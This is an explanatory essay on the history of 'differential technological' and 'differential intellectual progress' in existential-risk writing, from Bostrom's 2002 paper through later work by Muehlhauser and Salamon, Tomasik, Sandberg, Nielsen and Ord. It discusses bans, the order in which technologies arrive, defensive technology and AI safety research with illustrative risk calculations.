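# Differential intellectual progress in existential-risk writing from Bostrom to Ord

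## The problem these writers set out to solve

Differential intellectual progress is the proposal that people should advance knowledge that lowers the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe ahead of knowledge that raises it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon named the idea in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), broadening a proposal about technologies that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Existential Risks* (2002). Both proposals start from the claim that humanity's technical power grows faster than its ability to use that power safely, so effort should go to the latter. This concern is older than the field. Brian Tomasik opened *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, with Isaac Asimov's remark that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom" and Albert Einstein's that the power of the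 atom had changed everything except how people think.

The claim combines a diagnosis with a prescription. The diagnosis is that humanity's understanding, foresight and coordination lag behind its technical power, a problem called the wisdom gap here. The prescription does not automatically follow. Someone could believe in the gap and want governments to ban the worst technologies outright, or doubt that anyone can steer research at all. Someone who thinks wisdom is keeping up may still want vaccines to arrive before engineered viruses.

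The case for the diagnosis is partly economic. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Protection against a global disaster has no comparable market because it is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Scholars had also neglected the subject. Bostrom complained that they had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks.

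In one of Bostrom's examples, Australian researchers were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, for use in pest control. They accidentally created a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones, and they soon published the work openly. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

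Tomasik used a thought experiment to argue that wisdom grows more slowly than technological power. If people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so rapidly that they were close to building general AI, their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but in his view by less than they did over the extra centuries in the actual world. With cruder philosophy and worse political structures and social norms, they would have made worse decisions. The argument implies that some of the growth in wisdom takes calendar time, which faster technological progress cuts short. It assumes that philosophy, politics and social norms have improved almost without interruption through history, and Tomasik granted that conditions could also deteriorate during a long wait, for instance through a new cold war. The claim that wisdom grows more slowly than power remains a judgement, because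 "wisdom" covers treaties, moral philosophy and habits of cooperation, which have no common unit of measurement.

A later version of the worry concerns AI that does research itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. It also lists new tools for coordination and competent governance among the possible benefits. If so, the same acceleration would advance both dangerous technology and the means of managing it, and much would depend on which came first.

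### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom graded risks by scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal (one person), local (a region or people) or global (all of humanity). Intensity is how badly the disaster affects each member of the group. Victims can recover from endurable harms or learn to live with them, while terminal harms kill them or permanently cripple their prospects. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom defined them as risks whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

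Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity might also survive but never achieve what it could have, or reach advanced technology and use it to build something badly flawed. Bostrom's later restatement, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts the possibilities into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a flawed realisation of humanity's potential, and the ruin of a future that had begun well.

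In the definition, "risk" depends on what people can know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This is now known to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because the knowledge of the day left some probability of disaster. He later compared the situation to standing outside a cave that might contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe to enter for anyone who cannot tell.

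Some critics think the definition of existential risk is too narrow. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that it sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since it leaves out disasters that would cause suffering across the planet without ending humanity. Bostrom had already answered part of this objection. He wrote that an endurable risk is not necessarily acceptable or minor, and he classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable while calling it extremely horrible. Critics can still disagree with him about which disasters deserve attention first, and a definition cannot settle that. But the high bar separates out the disasters after which nobody can correct the mistake, and the argument for gaining wisdom in advance depends on that feature.

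### Why trial and error fails

People learned to handle most dangers by experiencing them. Bostrom listed dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, the Chernobyl reactor fire, earthquakes, epidemics and two world wars. In each case, survivors worked out what had gone wrong and changed their habits or rules before the next one. An existential catastrophe prevents this kind of learning, because it leaves either no survivors or survivors who can no longer recover what they lost. Bostrom concluded that the reactive approach is unworkable. People have to understand the danger before the catastrophe happens, and be willing to act on that understanding and bear the moral and economic costs.

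Existing institutions help less against existential risks than one might hope, because laws, moral norms and security policies grew out of experience with disasters that societies survived. Human fear developed the same way, and Bostrom thought it poorly calibrated to a kind of disaster that nobody has witnessed.

Humanity's long survival is reassuring evidence about natural hazards. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, or 200,000 years, would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, which is about two in a billion. Humans have lasted about that long, so the true rate is very probably far lower. (In 2002 Bostrom cautioned that no one can observe a record of extinction on their own planet, and that how much this should weaken the inference was an open question.) The survival record is not reassuring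 about engineered viruses or advanced machine intelligence, as Bostrom pointed out in 2013, because humanity has no history of surviving them. He described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had examined the issue, and added that they rely heavily on subjective judgement.

An article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) disputes the premise, arguing that humans are not powerful enough to make a weapon that could annihilate everyone, but can recover from the errors that accompany the normal advance of science. Bostrom could accept the point about recovery for nearly every error in history, and his list of survivable disasters supports it. The disagreement is over the limits of human power, and in particular whether those limits will change. Someone who is only fairly sure that a weapon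 capable of killing everyone is impossible still faces a risk in Bostrom's sense, and his definition also covers permanent damage short of annihilation.

Early understanding matters for another reason: an estimate of a tiny risk can itself be mistaken. Bostrom, drawing on work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, noted that most of the danger may lie in the chance that the reassuring analysis contains a hidden flaw. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the analysis. Then

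P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed).

In an invented example, scientists analyze a hazardous technology and estimate the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of error therefore adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times their estimate. Scientists who check the analysis can reduce that added risk, or can discover that the danger is real while there is still time to stop. Faster work on the technology does not automatically do either.

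Foresight alone may not be enough. Bostrom observed that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. These writers therefore see the problem as one of coordination as well as knowledge, since every government can understand that a technology is dangerous and still be unwilling to give it up first.

### Stopping, slowing and reordering

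Anyone who accepts the diagnosis has at least three different policies to choose from, and they are easy to run together.

Bostrom thought a watertight ban on a dangerous technology would be exceedingly difficult in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least where the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can tolerate some cheating, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that feed on the natural environment could cause human extinction. In an extreme case, he would have allowed a coalition of states to use force against a country that refused to restrict such technology, to stop it spreading until reliable defences existed.

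Slowing all technology is a different policy. Stopping it permanently would defeat the purpose, because Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes a permanent failure to develop technological civilisation. A temporary slowdown avoids that problem but does not change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a weapon is due in 20 years and the defence against it in 30. If everything proceeds at half speed, the weapon arrives in year 40 and the defence in year 60, so the unprotected period doubles from 10 years to 20. Delay can still help if only technology slows while diplomacy or moral reflection continues at its old pace.

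People can instead try to change the relative speed of different kinds of progress. In the same example, researchers who brought the defence forward by 12 years would have it ready in year 18, before the weapon, even if nothing delayed the weapon. Bostrom called his version differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he offered it as an alternative to a general slowdown.

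The writers from Bostrom to Ord are mainly concerned with this kind of reordering, though not exclusively. Tomasik, for example, suspected that advancing technology is harmful on balance, though with many exceptions, and his view is close to that of people who would slow technology generally.

### The writers and their dates

Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002. The journal's title page lists him in Yale's philosophy department. He then moved to Oxford, where he wrote his later work on the subject.

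Muehlhauser and Salamon followed in 2012 with a book chapter on the prospect that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field. Such an intellect could pursue a badly chosen goal with enormous power. In Bostrom's example, a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who posed it. Muehlhauser and Salamon both worked at the Singularity Institute in Berkeley, California, which announced in January 2013 that it had changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013).

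Tomasik, whose first concern is to reduce suffering, wrote his essay in October 2013. He kept revising it until December 2015, so the current version draws on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, when Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

In October 2014, Paul Christiano posted *On progress and prosperity* on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to the common argument that past progress has made life better and that further progress must therefore be very valuable. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built his account of existential risk around the idea that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom.

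## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom set out differential technological development in one short section of his 2002 paper. He begins by arguing that someone will probably break a ban on a profitable technology, and that with self-replicating machines a single violation could be fatal. Relying on a perfect ban is therefore most dangerous for the technologies that could do the most harm.

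People who cannot stop a technology may still be able to affect when it arrives. Bostrom claimed that "we" can influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially in what order, though how much depends on who "we" are. A single laboratory controls little beyond its own research, while a group of large governments can redirect much of the world's research money. Bostrom therefore advised changing the order by speeding up beneficial technologies of every kind, above all those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

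Violations of a ban do less damage when the aim is to delay a technology than when the aim is to prevent it altogether. Suppose a ban on a weapon holds for fifteen years and then fails. It didn't prevent the weapon, but it was still worth having if researchers used the time to finish a defence in year twelve.

### Nanotechnology, biotechnology and neutral advances

Bostrom's main example was molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building objects with atomic precision. He listed possible causes of sudden human extinction roughly in order of probability, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. The danger was a robot the size of a bacterium that could feed on organic matter and copy itself until it had destroyed the biosphere. Bostrom thought this weapon would be much easier to develop than a defence, which would have to work across the whole planet like an immune system.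 Without intervention, the weapon would probably come first, and humanity would be vulnerable until the defence was ready.

Bostrom wanted working defences against nanotechnology in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers. A few responsible holders might have the technology earlier, but he thought that once many parties share a technology, its further spread becomes extremely hard to prevent. Elsewhere in the paper he described rules that would permit machines for atomically precise construction but limit their uses, under thorough monitoring, until reliable countermeasures existed. Even if defences came first, states that were safe from a terrorist's replicators could still enter a nanotechnological arms race in which each had a strong reason to strike first.

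For biotechnology, Bostrom recommended promoting research into vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons and their means of delivery for as long as possible. Most of the protective items also help against natural epidemics, so money spent on them is not wasted if no attack comes. But vaccinated mice died in the mousepox accident, so protection is not guaranteed.

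Some advances help attackers and defenders equally, and Bostrom called these neutral from a security perspective. If a laboratory method doubles the productivity of both weapon designers and vaccine designers, neither side gains on the other. He thought such advances could still be worth having, because they may reduce natural hazards or bring benefits unrelated to security. He also welcomed neutral advances by countries "we identify as responsible", because they widen the technological lead over potential enemies.

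Both parts of this reasoning are open to doubt. The balance between attack and defence can stay the same while the damage grows. If defenders stop nine in ten attacks before and after an advance, but each successful attack now kills a million people instead of a thousand, the world has become more dangerous. Every country can also claim the exception for responsible countries, and its rivals will see the same advance as a threat.

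### The case for an early superintelligence

The same section of the 2002 paper recommends getting superintelligence early. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, called this passage remarkable given the later debate about superintelligence, and suspected that few people today would regard work on it as applying the principle.

Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the causes of sudden extinction. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point whatever they did, but that an early superintelligence could help with everything that came after it. It could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would follow soon after the first dangerous replicators. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was for people who think it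 important to reach superintelligence through uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives. Nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk if people face it alone, but only 2 per cent with a superintelligence's help. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. The result depends on these assumptions.

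| Assumption | Total risk, superintelligence first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence cuts the nanotechnology risk to 2% | 11.8% | 19% |
| Superintelligence raises the nanotechnology risk to 20% | 28% | 19% |
| Superintelligence cuts the nanotechnology risk to 2%, but a later superintelligence would itself carry only a 1% risk | 11.8% | 10.9% |

Nielsen doubted that superintelligence would favour defenders, and pointed out that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives reasons to take that possibility seriously, even for AI well short of superintelligence. It argues that AI often favours attackers in biology, because cures take longer to develop than new pathogens, and in critical infrastructure, where operators sometimes leave software unpatched for years or decades. Neither observation settles what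 a superintelligence could do, but Bostrom's conclusion depends on superintelligence favouring defenders.

His argument also depends on the risk from superintelligence itself staying about the same however long people wait. If researchers could use the extra years to make it much safer, waiting might be better. Bostrom later analysed this trade-off by separating state risks, which grow with time, from step risks, which come from a transition. He returned to timing in a 2026 paper.

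In the 2002 paper, Bostrom named three other technologies that could reduce many risks at once: intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. He thought they could make people smarter, individually and collectively, and make necessary regulation easier to enforce. He saw a strong initial case for pursuing them as vigorously as possible. In a footnote he conceded that smarter people can be wicked and that dictators can use surveillance, and he favoured arrangements in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen expected surveillance to increase risk by default. Later writers also disagreed about whether cognitive enhancement and faster computer hardware would help.

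### If every technology arrives in the end

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom addressed the objection that steering technology is futile. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the discussion. In it, a policymaker proposes cutting funding for a field because it might eventually lead to a dangerous technology. Scientists object that the cut would achieve nothing because someone will develop any feasible technology, and the more powerful a technology promises to be, the more certain its development is.

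Bostrom noticed that researchers almost never use this argument against an increase in their own funding, although extra money is also wasted if the work will happen anyway. He suspected a self-serving bias, but also saw how the double standard could make sense for a single country. Suppose a technology gives its inventors a small benefit and imposes a larger harm on the world as a whole. If others will build it regardless, the world suffers the harm in any case, and the country might as well take the benefit. This reasoning works only if holding back neither changes the outcome nor delays it. A ten-year delay, for example, would help if others used the time to build a defence.

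Bostrom did accept part of the objection, which he stated as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Anders Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development* traced this formulation to a 2009 paper by Bostrom. Sandberg added that the conjecture concerns whether an advanced civilisation could acquire every significant capability if it, or some small group within it, wanted to. It cannot literally mean that people will build every possible machine, because time and resources are finite and the number of possible designs is enormous.

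The conjecture does not specify when a technology will arrive, and the wait can be long. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although Sandberg notes that the manufacturing precision of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough. For well over a century, when the machine arrived depended on whether anyone chose to fund and build it.

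Bostrom answers the futility objection by arguing that even if a technology is certain to arrive, its effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funding decisions can change all of these. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he states the resulting principle that people should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. The 2002 definition emphasised only technologies that protect against other technologies, so the later wording covers natural hazards such as asteroids more explicitly.

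"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If it does, continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity first makes changes such as greatly improving preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true. He defined devastation more broadly than existential catastrophe, to include any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

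He still rejected a general halt to invention, but he thought it could be sensible not to pursue particular lines of research. His example was laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. A process that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make nuclear weapons easier to build, and he could not see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that.

Ideally a protective technology comes before the destructive one. Where that is impossible, Bostrom wanted the gap between them to be as short as possible, so that other countermeasures or luck might protect humanity until the defence arrives. In the earlier example, a weapon is due in year 20 and a defence in year 30. If each unprotected year brings a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the risk over those ten years is about 18 per cent. If researchers bring the defence forward to year 23, the weapon still arrives first,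 but the risk falls to about 6 per cent. Delaying a dangerous technology can also help, provided that societies are becoming better at managing such technologies.

Bostrom acknowledged that the urn comparison must be modified to fit this advice, because nobody can choose which ball to draw first if every ball's colour is a complete surprise. He suggested imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, with elastic bands linking some of them, so that pulling out one ball drags others along. These links seriously complicate the principle, because work on a protective technology may bring a dangerous one closer, and delaying the dangerous one may hold back its remedy.

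Bostrom called changing the order in which technologies arrive difficult but worth attempting. It seemed obvious to him, for example, that people should not work on bioweapons and should support better monitoring of disease outbreaks. But he argued that changing the order cannot by itself deal with a vulnerability that lasts for a very long time, as when the defence is much harder to build than the weapon, or when attackers keep the advantage even after technology has matured. For those cases he looked to policing and global governance, though he said he was not weighing their considerable dangers.

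### Whether anyone can stop a technology

Nielsen thought Bostrom had dismissed bans too quickly. He wrote that the locks on his house are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. His main counterexample was nuclear power. Opponents did not stop it altogether, but he found it plausible that they stopped or considerably delayed certain types of nuclear technology with large commercial potential. They did this mostly by raising the cost of development until companies left much of the field unexplored, rather than through a direct ban.

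Nielsen argued that a technology's commercial potential is not fixed, because public sentiment and other outside forces can change it radically. He was anticipating the reply that a technology too expensive to develop does not have large commercial potential, so Bostrom's claim still holds. Nielsen's point is a weakness in Bostrom's opening step, because the prospect of profit does not show that development is unstoppable if campaigners and regulators can take the profit away. But nuclear plants are large, visible and dependent on special materials, and Bostrom had limited his claim about watertight bans to technologies without those features. We can therefore infer little from the nuclear example about a virus that someone could make in a small laboratory.

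Nielsen also questioned how quickly technologies spread. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and from 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thought copying it might take well over a decade. A bottleneck like this lets governments delay a technology without persuading every potential developer.

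Sandberg surveyed many attempts at restraint and found mixed results. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but computer code crossed borders too easily. Decades of global effort have drastically reduced scientific research into illegal drugs but failed to stop their production. Some attempts have been more successful. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile uses of weather modification, and a 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross welcomed the protocol as the first time since 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use on the battlefield. Most countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and the treaties against chemical weapons have a fairly effective enforcement body.

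He concluded that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when developers can work cheaply and out of sight, or have strong incentives to continue. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Commercial products and open research are easier to restrain than the technology itself, because companies fear lawsuits and scientists depend on funding and reputation. Secrecy can also help. The United States has used secret patents to hold back a form of laser isotope separation, the line of work Bostrom wanted researchers to avoid.

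Most of these successes are weak evidence against Bostrom, because they involve technologies that few people wanted or that did not work well. Demand for reproductive cloning is very low, and weather modification was too unreliable for much military use. The European Union's restrictions on genetically modified crops are a better test, since those crops have a commercial market, but the restrictions apply in only one region. Sandberg names no cheap, easily hidden and widely desired technology that a ban has stopped worldwide. But a survey like this can easily miss technologies abandoned so early that nobody remembers them, so it may understate how often restraint works.

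Another criticism is that existential-risk writers are technological determinists. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the strong form of determinism as the view that technology follows its own logic and dictates social change. In the weaker form, society also shapes technology, but technical momentum is still the main influence. According to this criticism, scenarios of AI catastrophe understate how much institutions and interests determine which technologies people build and what happens afterwards.

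The charge is part of a broader argument about who decides. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that existing methods for studying existential risk are not fit for purpose and may even increase harm. The book version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes the field as dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that does not represent most people's values and aligns with the interests of elites who contribute to the risks. If they are right, the belief that a technology is inevitable is especially suspect when it comes from people who stand to gain from building it. Bostrom makes much the same point when he remarks on researchers who call funding cuts futile but never say the same of funding increases.

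Bostrom answers the charge of determinism by arguing that his principle is compatible with determinism but does not require it, since timing and order would matter even if every technology were bound to appear. Sandberg similarly denied that technology has a will of its own. He held that development is hard to redirect because so many people take part in it, but that innovation still involves choices about what to explore. These replies answer the objection to the principle, but they do not establish the completion conjecture. Sandberg described the conjecture as a denial that the path technology takes affects which capabilities people finally acquire, and examples from a few centuries cannot prove a claim about the whole future.

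Past decisions can also lock a society into a dangerous technology. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the example of the atomic bomb, which states adopted and then came to depend on, although relying on nuclear weapons in the long run is likely to lead to catastrophe. This suggests acting before a technology is adopted, while few groups have a stake in it. But people seldom know enough about a technology at that stage to see the need, a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma.

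Another reason to expect dangerous technologies to appear, even when nearly everyone judges them correctly, is the unilateralist's curse, which Sandberg drew on. The curse arises when any one of many independent actors can bring about a result that affects everyone. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful project is worth pursuing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With ten laboratories it is about 18 per cent. Laboratories can lower these figures by sharing information or agreeing to respect a common decision, so the difficulty of restraint depends on institutions as well as on the technology.

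### Making the principle usable

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to make the principle usable by research funders and regulators. They modelled their approach on climate policy, where advancing low-emission technologies reduces the harm from older ones. Policymakers who follow this approach start with a specific risk and ask which technologies across a whole portfolio would increase the risk, which would reduce it, and whether anyone can change their relative timing.

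Besides technologies that increase risk, the paper distinguishes three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, one of its co-authors, explained them with examples in his chapter:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, coded locks called permissive action links made nuclear weapons harder to misuse, though military resentment slowed their adoption and officers may have set some of the codes to a row of zeros.
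- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy can in place of fossil fuels.

The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. Some predictions have been embarrassingly wrong. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. During the Cold War, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thought prediction was easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when improvement is gradual, or when the technology spreads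 slowly enough for people to observe its effects. For instance, physicists knew that nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical reactions, so they could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones.

Even people who understand how a technology works may disagree about whether it protects anyone. Nielsen gave the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive. A country that has one may be more willing to attack because it no longer fears retaliation, and its rivals may act before the shield is complete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a related danger, that a leading military power strikes first because it expects others to develop the same defences and end its advantage. Some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change, but Bostrom warned against forms of it that would let individuals alter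 the climate on their own. Nielsen doubted that the category of protective technology was defined well enough to guide long-term funding, and recommended that independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds regularly reassess each line of work.

These doubts apply more to confident long-range classification than to the clear cases. Engineers at the US National Security Agency, Google and elsewhere, for example, are developing encryption that quantum computers cannot break, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could crack nearly all the encryption in current use. The threat is specific, the remedy acts directly on it, and people can test whether the remedy works. Sandberg expected the principle to work best under these conditions and worst for general-purpose technologies whose effects pass through many stages.

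There is fairly good evidence that people can speed up a technology. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their results forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considered them poor models because each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget in an arms race. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total shipments, and at that rate ten doublings cut the price by 89 per cent. Early buyers and funders therefore helped to make the technology cheap for later buyers.

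Speeding up protective technology also requires less agreement than stopping a dangerous one. If 20 funders each independently have a 10 per cent chance of supporting a useful defensive project, the chance that at least one supports it is about 88 per cent. Independent decision-making, which makes restraint fragile, therefore benefits the public in this case. New funding also meets less political resistance than a ban, which helps explain the appeal of defensive acceleration, or def/acc. This movement began with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *Beyond Defensive Technology* presents def/acc alongside Bostrom's proposal as one of several theories of defensive technology.

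*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which governments regulate AI lightly and rely on defensive technologies to contain the damage. It is pessimistic about this approach because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction, but it accepts that they might avert some risks. A good vaccine is valuable even if it does nothing against other weapons, whereas a plan that relies on defence alone can fail if it leaves one threat uncovered.

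*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes the case for delay more precise by modeling a society that does not know whether a new technology is harmful. Expanding the technology slowly gives people time to learn about the harm and to develop remedies. The time to develop remedies is more valuable if harms become harder to remedy once the technology is in wide use. Sandbrink and colleagues maintained in the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) that their approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely, and climate policy is an example of action at a late stage.

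It matters who slows down, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of restraint in AI, models how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

G is the initial gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the rate at which knowledge diffuses from the leader. With the invented values G = 12, a = 1 and δ = 0.1 per month, the follower catches up in about 7.9 months. Halving its research speed extends this to 12.2 months, while halving the diffusion rate instead extends it to 9.4. In one of the study's own scenarios, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity added only 1.3 months and lowered the risk by 4.8 points. According to the study, domestic rules to slow AI can also raise global risk, because they let the follower catch up. This matters for Bostrom's principle because delaying a dangerous technology in one country may not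 delay it worldwide, and may shorten the time in which the leader could respond.

Sandbrink and colleagues first called their proposal a principle of responsible innovation, but in their December 2023 revision they described it more modestly, as one lens for finding policies that decision-makers should then assess more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also replaced the original name. In *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the forum post that announced the first version, they saw merit in either counting methods and the design of institutions as technologies or extending the idea beyond technology. Bostrom had already used "technology" broadly enough in 2019 to include scientific ideas and ideologies.

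## How the proposal was widened from technologies to ideas

Bostrom's 2002 proposal is a rule for choosing between technologies. He mentioned peace, cooperation and democratic traditions in the same paper, but only as useful developments outside technology. A foundation could use his rule to favour vaccine research over work that might help someone build a biological weapon, but not to choose between a vaccine laboratory and a peace institute.

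The omission matters more for superintelligence than for vaccines. Even if engineers knew how to build a superintelligent machine and make it pursue any goal, they would still have to choose the goal, and better engineering would not settle that choice.

### The 2012 definition and the reason for it

Muehlhauser and Salamon quoted Bostrom's advice but argued that it was not enough for AI, because a good outcome from a rapid advance to superintelligence seemed to depend partly on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone created the first superintelligent AI. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Value theory asks what is worth wanting.

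Answers to such questions are not technologies in the ordinary sense. Nobody can manufacture a theory of value, and two machines built from identical parts can pursue opposite goals. But a mistake in the theory can be as deadly as a hardware fault. In Bostrom's example, a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device, and it may do so with every component working perfectly.

Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore recommended differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace progress on capability, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one.

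The entry for the term on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gives a reason to doubt that this will happen by default. Researchers need only general AI to build an unfriendly AI, but to build a friendly one they also need a theory of how to make it friendly to humanity. The danger lies in the years when general AI exists and the theory does not, as when a weapon arrives before its defence. If general AI is due in year 25 and the theory in year 35, research that brings general AI forward by five years lengthens the gap from 10 years to 15. Finishing the theory early would do no harm, provided that it does not also help people build general AI.

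Muehlhauser and Salamon described differential technological development as a special case of their proposal. Developing a technology is one kind of intellectual progress, so applying their rule only to technologies yields Bostrom's advice. But their rule also allows comparisons between technology and other fields. Tomasik used it this way when he tentatively suggested advancing the social sciences and cosmopolitanism relative to technology. Bostrom's concept only ranks technologies against one another. Michael Aird pointed out in a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis that it therefore could not have captured Tomasik's view that technology as a whole is relatively dangerous.

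The older proposal does not fit entirely within the newer one, because in 2002 Bostrom wrote about implementing technologies as well as developing them. A government that stockpiles an existing vaccine speeds up the implementation of a protective technology without anyone having to discover anything. Unless "intellectual progress" includes applying existing knowledge, part of Bostrom's proposal falls outside it.

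### How Bostrom widened his own terms

Bostrom himself also looked beyond technologies in his 2013 paper. He accepted that people can already reduce some small existential risks, such as asteroid strikes, but thought it more important to build humanity's capacity to deal with the larger risks that will arise later this century. He wrote that this would require "collective wisdom, technology foresight", and the ability to mobilise a strong global response when necessary.

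He also described the condition humanity should try to reach. People would have far more intelligence, knowledge, technology and resources, sounder judgement, and a much greater ability to coordinate. Their values would have stayed intact or improved. Technology and coordination increase the number of things humanity can do. Judgement helps people foresee what each option would lead to, and good values make them want the better ones.

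Bostrom used the example of a genie to show why technology and coordination are not enough. A fully reliable genie offers to grant humanity any wish for its future, and everyone agrees on the wish. This solves the problems of technology and coordination, but humanity could still choose a future that looks ideal at the time and is in fact dismally flawed. Bostrom counted this as an existential risk. He concluded that people who are deeply unsure what to aim for should preserve, and ideally improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable. In a note, he called for continued philosophical deliberation and for conditions that would help people eventually find the truth about central moral questions without making irrevocable mistakes in the meantime.

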